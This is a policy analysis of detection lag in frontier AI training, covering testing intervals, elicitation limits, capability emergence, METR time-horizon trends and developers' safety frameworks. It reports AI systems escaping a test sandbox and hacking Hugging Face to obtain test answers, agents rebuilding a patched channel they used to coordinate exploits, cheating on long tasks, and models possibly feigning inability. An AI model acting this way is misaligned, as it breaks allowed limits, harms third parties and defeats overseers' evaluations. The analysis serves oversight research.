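# Detection lag: the delay between a dangerous AI capability emerging in training and regulators learning of it

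## What is detection lag?

Detection lag is the time between an AI model acquiring a dangerous capability and a regulator learning of it. The capability might be breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help, or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. The models concerned are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them in private. A company's own staff are usually the first who can notice a new capability. Outsiders find out later, if the company tells them or if something goes wrong.

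The delay matters most to proposals for halting training when a model becomes too capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published one on 30 November 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he would block the training or deployment of a model that passes a set level of ability, unless its safety and security have improved to match. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that he suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. Training would continue during the detection lag, because such a body can act only on capabilities it knows about.

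### Training, testing and thresholds

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a frontier model into stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics or programming, a computer can check the answers. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Recent gains have come increasingly from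 post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use, so a dangerous capability may first appear after pretraining.

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers, so developers can save a snapshot of them (engineers usually say "checkpoint") at any point in training. Evaluators can test the snapshot while the original continues training, which means the results describe an older version of the model.

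A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far a model could help someone cause a specific serious harm, or cause it by itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes this from testing for impressive skills. A skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", which depends on who is using the model and what they already have. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Evaluators would therefore have dated the capability's arrival differently depending on whether they assessed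 written protocols or laboratory work.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which developers or regulators judge that a model needs new safeguards or a halt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define such thresholds in their safety policies. A model that crosses one must have stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. Regulators have often used the number of arithmetic operations in training as a proxy for ability. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10²⁶. Developers can count operations during training, but the count is a poor guide to what the model can do.

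A halt rule states what must stop, and when, once testing produces a particular result, called the trigger. The trigger may be set below the capability threshold to leave a safety margin.

### Five dates

Suppose a halt rule's threshold is the ability to carry out a complete network intrusion unaided, and a model reaches it partway through reinforcement learning. The model may well have improved gradually, but detection lag is counted from the day it reaches the threshold. The hypothetical timeline below starts on that day.

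| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The model has the capability | 0 |
| D1 | The developer runs a test that could show it | 18 |
| D2 | The developer recognises the capability | 27 |
| D3 | The regulator learns of it | 41 |
| D4 | Training stops | 46 |

The developer tests snapshots at intervals, and the previous round fell just before day 0, so 18 days pass before the next one. Staff then spend nine days scoring the results, repeating the tests that gave surprising ones, and debating whether those results are real. The developer takes two more weeks to conduct an internal review and prepare the notice to the regulator, within whatever deadline the law allows. The regulator and the developer's engineers need another five days to stop the run.

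Detection lag is D3 − D0, here 41 days. Response lag, the time from the regulator learning of the capability to training stopping, is D4 − D3, here five. Together they make up the period in which training runs on past the threshold:

(D3 − D0) + (D4 − D3) = D4 − D0 = 46 days.

D3 drops out of the sum. Telling the regulator sooner shortens the overrun only if training also stops sooner. If the regulator heard on day 30 and took 16 days to secure a halt, the overrun would still be 46 days. That is about half of a three-month training run, and the model may be a good deal more capable when training stops than when it crossed the threshold.

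*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, a 2026 analysis of how safeguards fail, lists three ways an evaluation can have no effect. They occur at different points between a dangerous capability emerging in training and regulators learning of it.

A capability may go undetected, in which case D2 never occurs. Staff may see the result but misjudge its significance, which lengthens the time from D1 to D2. Or they may understand it but put other priorities first, which delays D3 and D4.

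The dates can fall in a different order. If the developer stops the run on its own initiative on day 27, D4 comes before D3. Response lag is then minus 14 days, and the sum still gives the correct overrun of 27 days. If an outsider notices the capability first, the regulator may hear of it before the developer recognises it.

### Why nobody observes D0

A company can log the day it ran a test, the day its staff accepted the result and the day it sent a notice. It has no record of D0, the day the capability emerged, and must infer it from tests. A model's successes and failures on those tests are not equally informative.

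*AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives the example of running a hundred tests designed to make a model lie. If the model lies in one of them, there is strong evidence that it can lie. If it lies in none, evaluators can be certain only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they drew out the model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they drew out and what the model can do.

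How little does a failure prove? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works it out, and the answer is less bleak than "nothing". Take two hypotheses about a model, that it produces a harmful output at rate *p* or at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful output, the odds of the higher rate shrink by the factor

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and a rate of one in a hundred, the factor is about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds roughly fourteenfold. At one in a thousand, the factor is 0.77, so a clean result is barely evidence. At one in a hundred thousand, a clean result provides almost no evidence.

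These figures measure how often a model does something on a given set of prompts, but D0 depends on whether it can do it at all. Kaur finds that observing no instances of a rare harm barely changes the odds that the model is capable of it, however many prompts the evaluators use. A reproduced success from a procedure with a 5% false-positive rate multiplies those odds by 20.

Better testing narrows the asymmetry. If a test gives a positive result for 90% of models that have the ability and 10% of those that lack it, a single negative result divides the odds that a model has the ability by nine. But the 90% figure cannot be measured for a capability that no earlier model had, because there are no known cases to test. The calculation also assumes that the model is not deliberately holding back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a sufficiently discerning model can exactly reproduce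 the behaviour of one that lacks an ability, so anyone who infers inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating.

A developer can at best narrow D0 to a range of dates. Suppose a snapshot from day 10 fails a test and a snapshot from day 30 passes it. Barring a scoring error, D0 was no later than day 30. Day 10 is a much less certain lower limit, because evaluators with better tools might later find that the same snapshot passes. Since better elicitation can only move the estimate of D0 earlier, a detection lag counted from the first successful test is a minimum.

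### Capability, propensity and incident

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The condition matters because models often do not try. For example, a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to supply them, as *FUSE* (2026) points out.

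A propensity is what a model tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without being explicitly taught and conflict with the model's intended use or safety standards. Propensities can also distort tests of capability. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, and an evaluator could mistake that weak tendency for a lack of skill. The same paper measured four propensities, including risk aversion, and found that they led to predictable differences in performance between systems of similar ability.

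Regulators need to know about both a model's capabilities and its propensities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats capabilities as the measure of what harm is possible and propensities as evidence of how likely it is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists them as separate sources of risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A halt rule with a capability threshold applies even if the model seems well-behaved because, according to CSIS, an obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user.

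An incident is something a model actually did, or that someone did with it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation when its models escaped their isolated test environment. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get answers to the test. The break-in was an incident, the skill it took was a capability, and the readiness to cheat by attacking another company was a propensity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced that propensity.

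The public first learned of all this from the victim. Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). There had been signs inside OpenAI weeks before, when, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. OpenAI discovered this after an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate.

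A regulator, too, may learn of a capability only through an incident. The EU code separately requires serious incidents to be reported, according to the law firm BCLP. An incident helps date D0 in the same way as a successful test, by showing that the capability existed no later than that day. Like a failed test, a period without incidents doesn't prove that the capability is absent, since a model may have it but lack the propensity or opportunity to use it.

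### Why lag matters more to a halt than to a release

A developer can delay a model's release. In 2026, Anthropic held back new models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests, were not good enough. CyberScoop reports that the company also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing. Waiting costs revenue, but the public has no access to the model in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough tests before release could catch even a capability for misuse that emerges suddenly, in time for the developer to add safeguards or cancel the release.

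If the same wait happens during training, the model keeps changing in the meantime. When a result takes three weeks to confirm, the model trains for three more weeks, unless the developer pauses the run at every test and leaves its chips idle until then.

An unreleased model can still cause harm. Thieves may steal its weights, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that training or internal use of a powerful, misaligned model could lead to a loss of control. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Release gives developers and regulators an occasion to assess a model, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that systems in internal use may evolve without such checkpoints.

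Lag can also lead to a bad release decision. If tests miss a capability altogether, the developer may publish the weights, and nobody can recall them. That damage comes from an incorrect test result, and waiting for a correct one would have prevented it, but even a correct result can come too late for a halt on training.

The two decisions are easy to confuse, as news coverage of Anthropic's announcement shows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay about pretraining, which Anthropic put off from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. CyberScoop reported the six-week delay as a delay to the model's release. No measured capability triggered the delay, and there was no overrun because the run had not begun. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading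 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 46-day overrun in the invented case is slightly longer than that six-week delay.

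## How quickly do dangerous capabilities appear in training?

In the hypothetical case above, training ran for 46 days past the threshold. How serious that overrun is depends on how much a model can gain in 46 days. When a single skill is plotted against training compute, the number of operations used in training, it sometimes jumps from nothing to competence. Average performance across many tasks, tracked from month to month, rises much more steadily.

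### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of examples, in which performance typically stayed close to random guessing as models grew, then climbed well above it. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so until it reached about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

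Wei and colleagues argued that abilities that appear only in larger models could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. In one of their examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. That explanation proved wrong when Google's PaLM, a model of the same broad type trained with about eight times the compute, beat chance.

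If dangerous skills appear in sudden jumps, a model could go from harmless to dangerous between two rounds of testing. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long (tokens are the word fragments or digits that a model outputs) and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*ᴸ. This probability can stay near zero while *p* improves smoothly, then rise fast.

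"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability depended on how answers were scored. Scoring the same answers by how many digits were wrong turned the jump into steady improvement. With enough test questions, even all-or-nothing scoring showed the smallest models doing slightly better than chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

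The same arithmetic applies to a network intrusion. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps and a failure at any step ruins it.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% |

A model with a 0.80 chance of completing each step has a 56% chance of failing all 50 attempts at the intrusion, so evaluators could easily record no successes, then see more than a third of attempts succeed a few snapshots later. The assumption that steps succeed independently is crude, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that it is false of real models. An agent that notices a mistake may also be able to fix it. Even so, the curve keeps its shape as long as most steps have to succeed.

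The right-hand column matters to a regulator because completed intrusions cause the damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues more generally that the nonlinear measure is often the one that matters in practice, and that researchers may find the smooth one only after they have seen the jump. The left-hand column could still give warning if someone has broken the task into the right steps in advance and tests each of them.

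The example also makes D0 harder to date. An attacker who can retry easily doesn't need a reliable model. At a 1.2% success rate per attempt, a hundred attempts give about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A threshold therefore has to specify both the required success rate and the number of attempts allowed, or evaluators could date D0 weeks apart from the same results.

Some jumps persist under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared the exam results of snapshots taken during pretraining with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point, and the same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025),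 the results of small models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same point in training.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, attributes some of the reported jumps, but not all, to scoring. It is still unclear which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. A halt rule does not depend on the answer, because both sides accept that success on a whole task can rise from near zero to a high level as a model improves modestly. They disagree about whether better measurements would have predicted the rise.

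### Predicting an ability before it appears

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast a jump in ability using only models that still performed at about chance. They relied on the fact that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that using more fine-tuning examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

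They modelled performance on a task as a bent line,

performance = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is a snapshot's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing and *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Fine-tuning on *D* examples shifts the bend according to

*E*(*D*) = *k* · (log *D*)^α + *C*.

The team fine-tuned snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters (weights) on different amounts of data and fitted the curve. They then extrapolated the curve to values of *D* as small as the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning, and they compared that prediction with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

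The predicted bend was close to the real one on all four benchmarks. To test how early they could have predicted it, the researchers repeated the analysis without the later snapshots. On MMLU, the method worked using models with 4.3 times less compute than the ability required. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it worked with 3.9 times less. The margin was only 1.9 and 2.3 times on two language tests, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, respectively.

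Suppose a 90-day training run uses compute at a constant rate and an ability will appear on the last day. A fourfold lead would allow a prediction around day 23. With a lead of 1.9, the prediction would come on day 47, leaving 43 days of warning, slightly less than the 46-day overrun in the hypothetical case. Fine-tuning would take up some of that time.

The method also requires a named ability and a training set for it, often of at least a few hundred examples, so it can't be used to discover a danger nobody has thought of. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective on tasks that combine many skills, such as those agents perform, and an intrusion is one of these. Their most ambitious forecast was that Meta's LLaMA 2 family would start to solve APPS, a hard coding benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check the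 forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion. OpenAI has used models with a thousandth of the compute to forecast a larger model's results, but on tasks where models had already begun to improve.

The snapshots in these studies come from pretraining or from small models trained from scratch. None of the studies follows an ability through reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap because much recent progress has come from it. Snell and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for models trained in a different way, and pretraining loss is probably a poor measure once pretraining is over. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, links reinforcement learning to a shift from following procedures to planning strategically, which gives little reason to expect slower change. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result,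 which is easy to do for exploits.

### Growth from one model to the next

The best measurements of overall pace come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against the human completion time and finds where it crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

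METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with faster growth in recent years. In January 2026, using a larger set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's corrected fit, as of October, was 129 days for the period since 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158).

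METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

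If the horizon doubles every *T* days, it is expected to grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) during a lag of *t* days.

| Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Growth in 46 days | Growth in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 129 days (since 2023) | 8% | 28% | 62% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 12% | 43% | 102% |

In the table's middle row, a model with a ten-hour horizon at the threshold would reach nearly 13 hours by the time training stopped. But METR plots models by release date, so the table describes the frontier as a whole. A single model in training may improve much faster, since it starts from nothing and has to overtake its predecessor within months. Successive releases don't follow the trend closely either. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was a little over five hours. A 129-day doubling time implied about eight hours for Claude Opus 4.6,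 which came out two and a half months later, but METR now puts it at about 12.

Equal growth in the time horizon doesn't always mean an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

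The estimates are least reliable for the models that a halt rule would apply to. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its January task set. Only 31 tasks in that set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate, so cheating inflates the longest estimates.

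### The above-trend gains of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that its models had been improving faster than before. The model's *System Card* (2026) combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score per model. Anthropic's researchers fitted one straight line to the scores of successive Claude models before a break and another to the scores after it. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three previous models they chose as the break.

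That is a wide range, and the new model's score had large error bars, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to test it. Still, Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up. It attributed the gains to specific advances by human researchers and kept the details confidential. Nobody outside the company could have included those advances in a forecast, and the published trend showed no sign of them.

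The change in cybersecurity was starker. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a test from the same flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed, and Mythos Preview produced exploits very reliably. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. This resembles the 20-step example, since a moderate gain on one part of the work accompanied a far larger gain in finished exploits. However, Anthropic did not publish success rates for each step, and the two tests differ in other ways.

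Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would have very strong general capabilities, and it added a review before staff could use the model widely. But most results in the card describe the final snapshot, so they can't show when in training the model learned to write exploits.

Later evidence suggests that Mythos Preview wasn't a one-off. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone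 are compatible with a single step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, so a regulator who tracks only public releases would miss it.

### Forecasting a trend and forecasting a date

The average trend in METR's time horizons holds up well to scrutiny. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error of plausible size in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

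That second result matters more for a halt rule. Suppose someone uses the trend to forecast when models will reach a 40-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it takes about 155 days to grow by a factor of 2.3, so the forecast could be five months early or late even if the doubling time is exactly right. That error is much longer than the 41-day detection lag in the hypothetical case.

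Even people who follow the trend closely can underestimate it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls predicting that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. METR added Opus 4.6 in February. According to Metavert, METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for the model and now lists about 12, having corrected its method in March. Even starting from the lower figure, a horizon that doubled every 129 days would reach about 65 hours by the end of the year.

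It is even harder to predict when a particular dangerous skill will appear. METR expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a trend in software tasks can't be used to predict when a model will be able to help with a pathogen. Training data matters too. Snell and colleagues compared two series of models that differed only in their data, and abilities appeared earlier in one than in the other. And in the addition experiments, chance alone could decide which cluster a model fell into. A developer that repeated a training run with the same data and compute might find that a skill appeared at a different point, or had not appeared by the end.

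## How often are models tested during training?

Nobody can reliably forecast when a dangerous capability will appear, so developers have to test for it repeatedly. How often they test, called the evaluation cadence, limits how short detection lag can be. If a developer tests every three months, regulators will learn of a new capability about six weeks after it emerges, on average, even if the tests are perfect and the developer reports the results immediately.

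### From interval to delay

If a developer tests every *I* days, and a capability is equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests, the wait until the next test averages *I*/2 days and is never longer than *I* days. In the hypothetical case with the 46-day overrun, this wait was 18 days.

If tests can miss the capability, the wait is longer. Let each test catch it with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 1/*p* − 1 tests fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds another *I* days. The average wait is therefore

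*I*/2 + *I*(1/*p* − 1) = *I*(1/*p* − 1/2).

The *I*/2 is the delay between D0, when the capability appears, and D1, when the developer runs a test that could detect it. The rest of the delay is between D1 and D2, when the developer recognises the capability.

| Interval between tests | Average wait, *p* = 1 | Average wait, *p* = 0.5 | Average wait, *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 21 days | 49 days |
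| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 105 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days | 315 days |
| 180 days | 90 days | 270 days | 630 days |

A monthly test that catches half of what it looks for has the same average wait as a perfect quarterly test. If the quarterly test also catches only half (*p* = 0.5), the average wait is 135 days, which is longer than a three-month training run. One capability in eight gets past the first three quarterly tests and so goes undetected for at least 270 days.

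Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of catching the capability. Developers mostly repeat the same methods, and a method that missed a capability in March will probably miss it again in June. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which the tester takes several answers and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought it unlikely that the results were far too low, but running the same evaluations twice as often would not have made up for the missing techniques.

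The average wait can be much longer when some capabilities are harder to detect than others. Suppose a developer's method has a 90% chance per test of detecting each capability in one half of all dangerous capabilities, and only a 10% chance for each in the other half. A single test still catches 50% overall. With quarterly tests, the easier half take 55 days to find on average and the harder half take 855, so the overall average is 455 days. It would be 135 days if every capability had a 50% chance of being detected per test. If the method cannot detect a capability at all, the wait lasts until somebody changes the method.

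A model usually keeps improving during training, so a later snapshot may pass a test that an earlier one narrowly failed. This helps the developer only if the testing method can detect the improvement, which depends largely on elicitation.

### What the companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under these policies, the companies would typically test models during training, before deployment and after deployment. All three stated the intervals between tests in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute that older algorithms would have needed to produce an equally capable model. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

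The companies' later frameworks replaced those intervals with looser conditions.

| Developer | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months (2023), then at a fourfold rise or after six months (2024) | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months; no fixed interval for tests during training (2026) |
| OpenAI | Test at every doubling of effective compute (2023) | Test before deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold (2025) |
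| Google DeepMind | Test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Test the most powerful models "regularly", and any that show an exceptional increase in ability (2025) |

An advantage of the old compute rules was that they required more frequent testing when progress sped up. At a ninefold rise a year, effective compute quadruples about every 230 days. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, effective compute would quadruple about every 115 days, and a developer following the rules would test twice as often without anyone rewriting them.

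Testing each time compute quadruples worked less well inside a single training run. Suppose a 90-day run uses compute at a constant rate, with algorithms unchanged. If the developer tests on about day 22, total compute will not quadruple again until day 90, so a capability that appears on day 23 goes untested for 67 days. Fine-tuning and better tools can also improve a model while adding little compute, which is why Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set limits on the time between tests.

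In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, and reported that the extra days had allowed better elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Under the formula, if a rushed quarterly test catches half of all capabilities, a six-monthly test has to catch 80% to give the same average wait. If the quarterly test catches more than two-thirds, even a perfect six-monthly test gives a longer average wait. Anthropic has published no estimate of *p*, so outsiders can't tell whether the longer interval reduced the delay.

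Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had the fourfold and six-month conditions, but a rewrite in February 2026 removed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 was still current on Anthropic's policy page in December, relies on Risk Reports, which are public assessments of the company's models and safeguards. Each report describes them as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication.

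A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automating research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start at D2, when the developer recognizes the problem, so the rule does not limit the time from D0 to D2. The rule also does not cover a model in training that nobody has yet deployed internally.

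Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That is a fair reason not to fix a test's content years ahead, but a weaker reason not to fix its date. Anthropic may well test more often than it has promised. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on unreleased models and describes monitoring during training and a review before internal deployment. Anthropic also publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

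OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to deployment, covering planned releases and any agents used only internally that are a substantial advance on earlier systems. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on compliance with Californian and European rules, but kept the framework as the foundation of its risk management (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was rewriting the framework. It had concluded that a text dating mostly from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

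In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. The effect on detection lag would depend on how often a run had to stop for fresh evidence. If developers had to produce the documents only once, at the start, the documents would describe the model before it had learned anything from the run.

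OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs of its strongest models, which it did not do before. Monitoring cannot replace scheduled tests, because it can reveal a capability only if the model happens to use it during training.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess risk throughout a model's life. Besides a full assessment before release, they run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which it can define by time, training compute or stage of development, and must justify them in its framework. Two companies could therefore test at very different intervals and both comply with the code.

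### A low score for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 39% on that part.

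Stelling and colleagues object to commitments under which testing starts only once someone has noticed a jump in ability. The objection is strong because the tests are meant to reveal such jumps, and under this rule they start only after some less careful method has found one. A general improvement in coding might prompt a developer to test for hacking skills, but a narrow gain in a skill that nobody was watching would not. Staff would also have to agree on what counts as a jump, which would take more time.

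The frameworks' vague wording makes their testing schedules harder to enforce. A promise to test regularly is much harder for an outsider to check than a promise to test every 90 days. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

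The study graded companies' written frameworks, and what they do in practice may be better or worse. It was published in December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its framework, so the version that scored highest is no longer in force.

### How long outside testers get

Outside testers can supply methods that the developer lacks, which would make repeated tests more independent of one another. But they usually get access late, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that they typically have days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, while some outside testers get no access before release.

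With more time, testers can design methods for the particular model, fix broken tests and repeat those that gave odd results. Charnock and colleagues argue that this reduces both missed capabilities and false alarms, so developers may also benefit from a longer assessment.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that by July 2026, some testers were getting days to test models, down from weeks. They often shared a single access point with other testers, and a usage cap kept them from running large evaluations.

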